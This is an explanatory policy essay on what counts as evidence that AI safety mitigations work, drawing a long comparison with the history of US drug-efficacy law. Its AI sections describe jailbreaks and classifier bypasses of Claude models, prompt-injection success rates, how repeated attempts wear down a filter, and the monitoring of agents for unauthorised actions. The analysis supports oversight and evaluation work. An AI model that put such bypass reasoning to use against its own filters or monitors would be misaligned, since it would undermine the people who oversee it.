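# Requiring evidence that AI safety mitigations work

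## What does it mean for an AI safety mitigation to work?

An AI safety mitigation, also called a safeguard, is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, usually apply several at once. They do so because the knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to spread a pathogen or break into a power company. Developers describe these measures at length, but it is far less clear how much harm the measures prevent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review for governments, that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are" at preventing harm.

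That uncertainty raises the question of whether regulators should be satisfied that an AI developer has installed safeguards, or should also demand evidence that the safeguards reduce harm. If they demand evidence, what evidence would be good enough?

### What the measures do

Mitigations address two broad kinds of harm: misuse, where a person uses a model to do damage, and malfunction, where the system does damage nobody asked for. Malfunction matters more as developers sell agents, which are AI systems that run code, send messages and take other actions with little supervision.

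Refusal training changes the model itself, mostly to prevent misuse. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and on people's ratings of its answers. They also devise their own attacks and train the model to decline those. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, this training alters surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A user who rewords a dangerous request or breaks it into steps may still get an answer.

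A filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller AI model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block either. It too is mainly a defence against misuse, and it can catch requests that slip past refusal training. Some filters read the model's internal computations as well as the text. *AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* recommends that filters take in the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful purpose over several turns. Such a filter can still miss a purpose split across separate conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires to touch together, so that neither conversation looks like car theft.

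Monitoring can, in principle, cover that gap. The developer watches for patterns in use over time, across conversations or accounts, and responds by closing an account, sending the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, calling the police. The response may come after the harmful answer has gone out, so monitoring often limits harm that has already begun. With agents, developers also monitor the model's actions and the reasoning it writes out before acting to catch unauthorised steps, so monitoring guards against malfunction as well as misuse.

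Access limits determine who can use a model and what the model can interact with. Identity checks, special tiers for verified professionals and gradual release keep dangerous capabilities away from people likely to misuse them. Sandboxing means running an agent in a closed environment with restricted files and little or no internet access. This limits the damage a malfunctioning agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from doing any job that requires the outside world.

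### Presence, performance and harm reduction

People who say a mitigation works may have different kinds of evidence in mind. Evidence of presence shows that the mitigation is installed and running. Evidence of performance shows how well it does on a test, such as what share of harmful requests it blocks. Evidence of harm reduction shows that less harm occurs with the mitigation than would occur without it. This last kind is the hardest to get because nobody observes what would have happened without the mitigation.

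A set of classifiers that Anthropic built in 2026 shows how much these can differ. On June 9, the company released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. On launch day, it was therefore easy to show that the classifiers were present.

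Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The filter was in place throughout but did not stop this technique. After learning of the finding, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

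By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and could report that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. This is evidence that the classifier performs well against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well it would perform against a new one.

Did the repair reduce harm? Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt that it reduced much. Many less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. A blocked user could simply go elsewhere. The user might not even have to leave, because Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same flaws. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had been minor. The same reasoning applies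 to the repair: if a bypass gives attackers nothing they lack, closing it takes nothing away from them. The 99% figure can be perfectly accurate while the harm prevented is close to zero. (The classifiers as a whole may still prevent a good deal, since their main targets are abilities that weaker models do not have.)

The comparison also changes over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), Anthropic imagines a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A finding that a filter reduces harm can therefore go out of date even if the filter and the model stay the same.

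Disputes about safeguards are often about which kind of evidence counts. For example, SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's protections. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. The second point is about harm and could be true even if the filter had failed. Anthropic also said that a review of recent usage had found no sign of bypasses producing dangerous content, but such a review can find only what the company's monitoring can detect.

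A mitigation that does poorly in tests may still work in practice. If most would-be attackers give up at the first refusal, a filter that experts defeat in an afternoon can still prevent a lot of harm.

Developers do not always treat having a mitigation in place as enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties the risk of misuse both to the safeguards that developers install and to how they test them. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, also discloses in the essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had the classifiers but judged them inadequate by a standard it had set itself.

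### A hundred tries at a 99% filter

A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests sounds nearly complete. Suppose, though, that one user tries 100 times, and that each try has a 1% chance of getting through regardless of what happened before. The chance that every try fails is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

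The user's chance of getting past the filter passes 50% at the 69th try and reaches 95% at about the 300th. To keep that chance below 1% for a user who tries a hundred times, the filter would have to block about 99.99% of requests. Repeated tries take little effort because a script can send them.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are neither, and the errors run in both directions.

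In some cases 63% is too high. Suppose one request in a hundred always gets through and the other ninety-nine never do, so the average success rate is 1%. A user who picks one of these requests at random and sends it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success. More generally, the formula overstates the attacker's chances if some attacks are more likely to succeed than others and each attack's chance stays the same from try to try. VentureBeat reported results like this for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably some of the test cases resisted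 almost every attempt. Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, though in a different test. Monitoring can also limit the number of attempts. If the developer closes the account after the tenth suspicious request, the attacker can't send the other ninety unless they are spread over several accounts.

In other cases 63% is too low, because attackers learn from each refusal. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, has more than a 1% chance of success on the next request and can share the prompt with other people. The 99% figure also comes from a particular set of test requests, and a skilled attacker need not use similar ones.

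The risk also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. The 63% is the chance of at least one leaked answer. If a harmful project requires five, the chance of getting at least five in the same hundred tries is about 0.3%, still assuming independence.

A common argument for using several safeguards together, a strategy called defence in depth, assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If refusal training and a filter each miss 1% of harmful requests, then under this assumption both miss only one request in 10,000. But a disguise that gets a request past one may well get it past the other, such as translation into a language that is rare in the training data of both. The combined miss rate is then between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and measuring it requires testing the safeguards together.

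### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, a treatment's effect under test conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in ordinary use. In a trial, doctors select the patients and check that they take their pills, while patients outside trials forget doses and have other illnesses. Drug law often uses the two words interchangeably. US law, for example, requires evidence of a drug's "effectiveness", but that evidence comes mainly from controlled trials, which researchers would say measure efficacy.

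The difference between efficacy and effectiveness is large for AI mitigations. A filter's score on a prepared set of prompts measures its efficacy, while its effectiveness depends on real users, who write in many languages, upload images and come back the following week with a different approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for a related problem with AI systems in general, which is that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Results can also differ greatly from one test to another. The prompt injection attack that succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the testers ran it in a constrained coding environment. Bengio and colleagues partly attribute the shortage of real-world evidence to the pace of development, which leaves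 little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

Efficacy and effectiveness differ in where the effect is measured, which is a separate question from whether performance or harm reduction is being measured. A filter could block 99% of harmful requests both in the laboratory and in daily use, and still prevent little harm because the people it blocks turn to another model.

Testing a mitigation requires a specific claim about what it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. The next steps are to list the safeguards and gather evidence that they are sufficient. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied drug regulation as a model for regulating AI, observes that makers of general-purpose systems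 rarely make claims specific enough to check.

### Why compare AI with drugs?

From 1938, US law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added a requirement to prove that the drug was effective in 1962, and regulators then had to apply it to thousands of drugs already on sale. This history provides a long record of what regulators gain, and what difficulties they face, when they start requiring evidence that something works.

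The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug is itself the product, while a mitigation is attached to one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. If a regulator finds that a drug does nothing, it can take the drug off the market, and patients lose a treatment that wasn't helping them. Removing a filter that does nothing would leave the model on sale and make nobody safer. A requirement for evidence about mitigations would therefore have to govern whether the developer may release the model, in what form and to whom.

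## How did drug law come to demand proof that a drug works?

The first federal drug law in the United States, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, did not require proof that a drug worked, or even that it was safe. It let the government seize impure drugs and drugs with "false and misleading" labels, and it made manufacturers list eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol. Patent medicines, which were heavily advertised branded remedies, accounted for 72% of drug sales by 1900, according to the historian Junod in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, and their makers promoted inert products at least as vigorously as active ones.

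In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that a false promise of a cure did not count as a false label under the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. The case concerned a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer. The Court read the Act as covering false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what the drug could do. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false therapeutic claims, but only if the seller intended to defraud the customer. The government therefore had to prove that the seller knew the product was worthless.

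The case of Banbar showed how hard it was to prove fraud. Banbar was a supposed cure for diabetes, made from milk sugar and a plant called horsetail. Insulin, which scientists had isolated in 1922, could keep diabetics alive, but some were refusing it in favour of Banbar. In the mid-1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that enforces US drug law, seized the product and charged its maker with fraud. He produced thank-you letters from customers, and his lawyer argued that a man who received such letters had no reason to think his product didn't work. Officials compared a representative group of the letters with the writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause of death.

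The maker won. His letters were worthless as evidence about the drug, but they helped him because the legal question was what he had believed. Banbar stayed on the market until Congress replaced the law in 1938. A rule that punished AI developers only for knowingly overstating their safeguards would have the same gap, because a developer could sincerely believe in a safeguard it had never tested properly.

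### Proof of safety, and approval by default

Drug law changed only after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the liquid's taste and colour but not its safety. In an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says that a basic literature search would have revealed serious problems with the solvent. More than 100 people died. Even then, the FDA could act against the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

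Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA a new drug application before selling a new drug. The application had to include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug was safe. But Congress assumed that most drugs would reach the market. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. By 1962, 9,457 applications had taken effect.

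The 1938 law gave the FDA some power over useless drugs as well. A drug for cancer or diabetes that did nothing could count as unsafe, and the agency kept many such products off the market. One official explained in the 1950s that a drug is unsafe if no possible benefit offsets its potential to kill or injure. Similarly, an AI safety filter that does nothing can still cause harm if a developer releases a more dangerous model because it trusts the filter.

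For most drugs, though, the FDA could do little about weak evidence of benefit. When Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied to sell Lutrexin, a drug meant to treat premature labour, prevent miscarriage and relieve menstrual pain, the FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to support those claims. The FDA still let the application take effect because safety was the only legal test, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973).

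### The Senate hearings and thalidomide

By then, medical researchers knew how to run better studies. In 1948 the British statistician A. Bradford Hill and his colleagues published a trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. Post-war Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, so the researchers felt justified in choosing at random who would get it. Random assignment also kept doctors from picking their healthier patients for the new treatment, as they tend to do, which makes a treatment look better than it is. Many researchers were slow to follow. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, meaning no comparable patients who went without the treatment.

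US Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry in the late 1950s because of its high markups. (Junod dates the start to 1958, Swann to 1959.) The companies replied that research was expensive, which led the senators to ask what the research consisted of. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". Goodrich had read the companies' applications, and he said that commonly a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

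Other witnesses agreed that the research was poor. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb accepted the industry's point that most research fails, but added that the companies "market so many of their failures". Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed it, and at first the White House did not support it.

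The thalidomide disaster ended the deadlock. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe that some women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research and sent the application back as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. When she learned in early 1961 that the drug could damage nerves, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked it to severe birth defects. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, not counting stillbirths. About 17 were in the United States, and around ten of those came from samples that the company had given to more than 1,000 doctors as part of a supposed investigation.

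Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page in July 1962. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments that October.

However, the problem with thalidomide was safety, and it seemed to work well as a sedative. The requirement to prove effectiveness addressed the problem that the hearings had uncovered, and the disaster won it enough votes to pass. Thalidomide did expose two other weaknesses in the old law. The drug would have gone on sale automatically if Kelsey had missed her deadline, so the amendments made companies wait for the FDA to approve a drug. Many patients who took the samples also did not know that the drug was experimental, so the amendments required researchers to obtain patients' informed consent. Congress also applied the effectiveness requirement to drugs that the FDA had already allowed on sale based on safety alone.

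### A mild standard and a demanding one

Since 1962, the FDA has had to refuse to approve a drug unless there is "substantial evidence" that it will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have" when people use it as the label directs. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect.

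The words "substantial evidence" by themselves set a low standard. In American law, they mean less than a preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil cases, which requires showing that a claim is more likely true than not. A former FDA chief counsel placed substantial evidence between a preponderance and a "scintilla", or trace. Congress could have required a preponderance but did not. The evidence does not have to convince every expert, and the new drug does not have to be better than drugs already on sale.

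The demanding words are "adequate and well-controlled". They came out of a last-minute compromise, and industry representatives agreed to them without grasping their importance. The lawyer for the government department in charge of the FDA recognized their importance at once, remarking that the language "gives us all kinds of power", especially the word "adequate".

The first phrase determines how convincing the evidence must be, and the second determines what counts as evidence. Ten thousand sincere letters from patients might persuade a jury that a drug probably works, but they would not count under the 1962 law, because nobody can tell from them what would have happened to the patients without the drug. A single well-run trial could count even if it left some experts doubtful.

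The law also ties the evidence to the company's claim. A company that claims only that its drug relieves headaches does not have to show that it prevents strokes. But the company must claim some use, because it cannot sell the drug without an application and a label that state what the drug is for. The AI Now Institute observed that makers of general-purpose AI systems seldom make claims specific enough to check. One reason may be that they face no such requirement.

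### What the rules of 1969 and 1970 required

Congress had not defined "adequate" or "well-controlled". For several years the FDA gave companies little guidance beyond letters explaining why it had rejected their applications. It wrote detailed rules only when it began removing older drugs from the market and companies demanded hearings. Herbert Ley, who headed the FDA's medical bureau and then the agency itself, pushed the rules through. The FDA published them in September 1969 and again in May 1970, and their main elements remain in the current regulation, 21 CFR 314.126.

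Suppose a company wants to show that a pill cures colds. It must write a protocol stating the study's aim and methods, and it must choose patients who really have colds. It needs a control group, because almost everyone recovers from a cold and even a useless pill would seem to cure them. It must assign patients to the pill or the control so that the two groups are alike, usually at random. It must take steps to reduce bias, the most common being blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the pill. It must define what counts as recovery and measure it reliably, and it must analyse the results with methods that can show whether the difference between the groups is more than chance. The 1970 rules also required a standardised drug, with a fixed strength, purity and dosage form, so that the results would apply to a specific product.

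The FDA's draft guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains that a study must separate the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation and spontaneous changes in the disease.

The rules never made any one design compulsory. The 1970 version recognised four kinds of control, and the current regulation adds comparison between doses:

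- With a placebo control, one group receives an inactive substance in place of the drug.
- With a dose-comparison control, groups receive different amounts of the drug. If the drug works, a higher dose will often do more.
- With a no-treatment control, the comparison group receives nothing. Patients know which group they are in, so this suits outcomes that their expectations can't easily change.
- With an active control, the comparison group receives a drug that already has good evidence behind it. Beating that drug is strong evidence. Matching it is weaker, because two drugs that both failed in the trial would also match.
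- With a historical control, researchers compare their patients with earlier patients, or with the known course of the disease. The FDA accepts this in limited circumstances, for example when the disease follows a predictable course and the effect is too large for bias to explain.

The 1969 version of the rules also excluded uncontrolled studies as evidence of effectiveness. The version that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1973 allowed uncontrolled or partially controlled studies to support a claim, but not to be the only basis for it. The FDA would not consider "isolated case reports", "random experience" or reports too sketchy for scientific evaluation. Most of the evidence Goodrich had seen in the applications was of these kinds. When experts first reviewed Lutrexin, Hynson submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The experts found the claims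 for the drug inappropriate or unsupported.

### Why two trials?

Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural. The FDA generally took this to mean at least two successful trials (Steinbrook 2026, *Outrage of the Month*). The 1969 rules required two positive studies from any company that wanted a hearing to defend an older drug.

The statistical case for a second trial is simple. A trial usually counts as a success if a useless drug would produce such a favourable result by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided significance level of 0.025. If two trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug passes both is

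0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

or about 6 in 10,000, compared with 250 in 10,000 for one trial.

Those figures apply only if the drug is useless. A regulator sees that a drug has passed and wants to know how likely it is to be useless anyway. That depends on what share of the drugs companies test work, and on the trial's power, which is the chance that a working drug passes.

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, that 100 of them work, and that each trial has 90% power. After one trial, 90 of the working drugs have passed, along with about 22.5 of the 900 useless ones, so 20% of the drugs that pass (22.5 out of 112.5) are useless. After a second trial, 81 working drugs remain and on average only 0.56 useless ones, which lowers the useless share to about 0.7%. However, the second trial also rejects nine working drugs by chance.

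The next table repeats the calculation for different starting points.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of drugs that pass one trial | Useless share of drugs that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

One trial is a good test of whether a drug works if half of all candidates do, but if only one in fifty works, most drugs that pass one trial are useless. Likewise, the less reason there was to expect an AI mitigation to work, the less confident we should be in it after a single good test result.

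However, chance errors alone do not require a second trial. A company could run one larger trial and demand a result that a useless drug would produce only 0.0625% of the time. This would protect against luck as well as two ordinary trials do, and 90% of working drugs would pass instead of 81%. By the usual formula, it would take about 1.9 times as many patients as one ordinary trial, slightly fewer than two ordinary trials. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria behind the two-trial approach.

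A single trial, however large, cannot reveal its own design flaws. Suppose one trial design in twenty has a flaw that makes any drug look effective. For example, patients might realize from the side effects that they are taking the drug, and then report feeling better. Repeating the same trial would repeat the flaw, so a useless drug would pass both trials about 5% of the time, some eighty times as often as multiplying the two trials' false-positive rates suggests. The FDA therefore regards two trials with different designs as potentially more persuasive than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

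The calculation also assumes that the regulator sees every trial. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would have about a 2.5% chance of getting at least two successes. If it could submit only the successes, the two-trial rule would protect patients no better than a single trial whose result had to be reported. In draft guidance, the FDA says that all relevant trials should count, and that a sound trial showing no effect can cast doubt on the positive ones.

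### The return to one trial

Congress relaxed the requirement in 1997 by allowing the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency judges that together they establish effectiveness. Confirmatory evidence can be, for example, a trial of the same drug in a related disease or laboratory evidence of how the drug works.

The exception soon applied to many approvals. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined the new drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. Califf told Al-Faruque that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence.

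In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence was now the agency's "default position". Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They accepted the arithmetic for two trials but thought it belonged to a time when companies tested substances without knowing much about how they worked. Today, they argued, researchers can often show that a drug acts on its biological target and changes the course of the disease, so a company starts its main trial with good reason to expect success. Their argument puts modern drugs nearer the bottom row of the table.

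Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, a surrogate endpoint. Its effect was so strong that it later showed up in national death statistics. But a second trial matters more for a drug with a modest benefit, because an effect as large as imatinib's is hard to miss. The medical news outlet AJMC expected the new default to mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since many cancer and rare-disease drugs already reached the market on the evidence of one trial.

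Prasad and Makary argue more convincingly that counting trials is no substitute for judging their quality. If the control group receives an outdated treatment, or the company chooses its analysis after seeing the data, two or even four trials can all mislead. They also kept the right to ask for a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures a surrogate or short-term outcome, since in those cases there is less biological reason to trust a single result.

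Much of the criticism concerned how the officials had made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked whom they had consulted and what data they had based the decision on, and objected that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial". Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer centre, said that the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Califf found the scientific factors in the article reasonable but thought a journal article was too short to set out such a policy. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) described the change as unlikely to produce the "surge" in drug development that the officials predicted.

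Steinbrook, who directs health research at the consumer group Public Citizen, asked whether the article was official policy or the personal view of two people who might soon leave. He also accused the FDA of applying its standards inconsistently. In March 2026 the agency approved a wider use of leucovorin, a form of folate, for a rare brain condition. According to Steinbrook, the approval rested on published case reports and the FDA's own review of the literature. If he is right, it was not supported by even one controlled trial. The National Center for Health Research objected to the principle itself, arguing in *NCHR Comments On FDA's Draft Guidance Regarding the Confirmatory Evidence* that the FDA should consider relying on a single study only in the most urgent circumstances and with particularly strong evidence.

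The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 supplied some of the missing detail. It describes two main ways to qualify with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from well-controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. Or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial, with a broad range of patients, an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, and consistent results, and support it with evidence from early research. The FDA also warns that the usual 0.025 threshold may let through too many false positives when there was little prior reason to expect a drug to work, which is the problem in the top row of the table. For some serious or rare diseases, however, it may accept a looser threshold.

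This is more careful than the February article, but it leaves much to the agency's judgement. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), suggested that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify omitting it. The firm also wanted examples of what makes a trial "highly persuasive". European regulators have accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only when the trial is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is considerably stronger than usual. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

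The FDA has not finalised the guidance. The comment period closed on September 22, and on December 3, 2026 Clinical Supply Leader still described the document as a draft. Neither Prasad nor Makary holds the post he had in February. Even a final version would not bind companies or the agency, and it would not change the statutory definition of substantial evidence or the regulation on what makes a study adequate and well-controlled.

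## What happened when the standard was applied to drugs already on sale?

When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, about 4,000 of the drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone were still on the market. Manufacturers were also selling thousands of copies, known as "me-toos", that the agency had never reviewed. Their makers relied on the original company's application instead of filing their own. By 1969, according to an estimate that the U.S. Supreme Court later cited, there were five identical or similar products for every drug with an application.

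Congress gave manufacturers two years, until October 1964, to gather evidence that their existing drugs worked. Little happened. In 1964 the FDA ordered companies to report how they were marketing approved drugs and to submit data for any promotional claims that went beyond the label. The companies did not comply, and their trade association challenged the order in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972) that the case was still pending in September 1970.

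The review, known as the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI), finally began in 1966. By 1984 the FDA had finished most of it and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, though a few cases are still open.

### Thirty panels and 16,000 claims

James Goddard, who became FDA commissioner in 1966, asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to make the first judgements. The Academy's *Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council's Division of Medical Sciences*, a guide to the project's archive, describes how 180 specialists worked in thirty panels, each covering a field such as allergy, dentistry or psychiatry. They drew on the company's submission, any further evidence they requested from the company, the FDA's files and the medical literature. On the submission form, which survives in the guide, the company had to list only about five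 to ten key references, along with any unpublished material it wished to add. Since the company picked the references, the panels saw what it considered its best case.

The panels judged each claim on a label separately, so a drug sold for four conditions could receive four different ratings. The FDA (2014) lists the six possible ratings in its labelling rules:

- effective
- effective, but (meaning that the panel had a reservation)
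- probably effective
- possibly effective
- ineffective
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that combine two or more drugs in set proportions

Between October 1967 and April 1969, the Academy sent the FDA 2,824 reports on about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. In its final report, the Academy called the quality of the evidence poor.

The "effective, but" rating caused trouble because, under the law, a claim either had substantial evidence behind it or did not. A "probably effective" drug could move into either group once its maker had done more research, but it was unclear what a company should do about a panel's reservation. In 1971 the Academy reviewed the "effective, but" drugs in eighteen fields again. The FDA had returned 327 reports to it early that year, presumably for this purpose, and waited until October for the answers.

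### How a rating became a removal

The panels only advised the FDA. The agency evaluated each report, published its own rating in the *Federal Register* (the government's official journal) and gave the company time to find better evidence. A company had 12 months if its drug was rated "probably effective", six months if it was rated "possibly effective" and 30 days if it had the lowest rating. The drug could stay on sale in the meantime.

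If the evidence was still inadequate, the FDA was supposed to give notice that it planned to withdraw approval. One such notice, in the Federal Register (1972), gave companies 30 days to say whether they wanted a hearing. If they did not, the FDA would withdraw approval without further notice.

Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing these drugs without knowing what the panels had concluded. The FDA therefore decided that a label was misleading if it repeated a claim rated below "effective" without disclosing the rating. A company that kept such a claim had to print the rating in a prominent box on the drug's labelling and in its advertisements.

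When the FDA published the lowest rating, it replaced the panels' word "ineffective" with "lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness". The new wording better fitted the law, which put the burden of proving that a drug worked on the company.

Protamide, an injection for shingles, shows what companies offered as proof. The FDA had approved it as safe in 1944. Two panels rated it ineffective for shingles, and a third rated it "possibly effective" for shingles that affects the eye. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Cooper Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner, Federal Food and Drug Administration* (1974), the company submitted sworn statements from five doctors, letters from fifteen more and nine published studies. Eight of the studies were favourable, but six of those had no control group. In another of the eight, 50 patients received Protamide and six received salt water, and the researchers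 wrote only one sentence about those six. The ninth study, from 1968, was by far the most sophisticated, and it found that the drug did nothing. After two years of letters and meetings, the FDA withdrew approval without a hearing.

The company argued that pain is too subjective for controlled studies and that the FDA should rely on the judgement of experienced doctors. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this. The judges reasoned that researchers need especially careful controls when a symptom is hard to measure. They also noted that the company's lawyer had said a controlled study was already under way. The court's reasoning about controls also applies if AI developers point out that the harms their safeguards are meant to prevent are hard to measure.

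### Panalba and the combination rule

Five of the panels reviewed products that combined an antibiotic with either a second antibiotic or a sulfonamide, an older type of antibacterial drug (Mintz, 1969, *FDA and Panalba*). The biggest fight was over Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957.

Panalba combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Thirty experts unanimously rated it and Upjohn's related products ineffective as fixed combinations. Novobiocin often caused rashes and liver problems, and bacteria quickly became resistant to it. The FDA was willing to keep novobiocin on sale by itself, but only as a second-choice drug against staph infections. Patients who took Panalba ran novobiocin's risks without good evidence that it added to the tetracycline's effect.

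The FDA proposed to remove the products in December 1968. Upjohn obtained a 120-day extension and submitted letters from doctors. When the FDA ordered the removal anyway in May 1969, Upjohn won an injunction that blocked the order until the agency had dealt with the company's objections. The FDA rejected them and issued its final order in September. It published its first rules on what makes a study adequate and well-controlled the same day, so Upjohn could complain that it had not known in time what evidence to collect.

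Upjohn also argued that Panalba's popularity proved its worth, saying that 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly and that patients had received more than 750 million doses. Sales of Panalba and the related products exceeded $30 million a year. But these figures could not show how the same patients would have fared on tetracycline alone. The Sixth Circuit upheld the removal in *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (1970). The judges examined the company's 54 documents, many of them testimonials, and agreed with the FDA that none described an adequate and well-controlled investigation.

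The law allowed the FDA to withdraw an approval only on the basis of new information, and Upjohn argued that there was none. The court also rejected this argument, ruling that the panels' conclusions counted as new information. Without that ruling, drugs across the programme could have stayed on the market simply because nobody had studied them since their approval.

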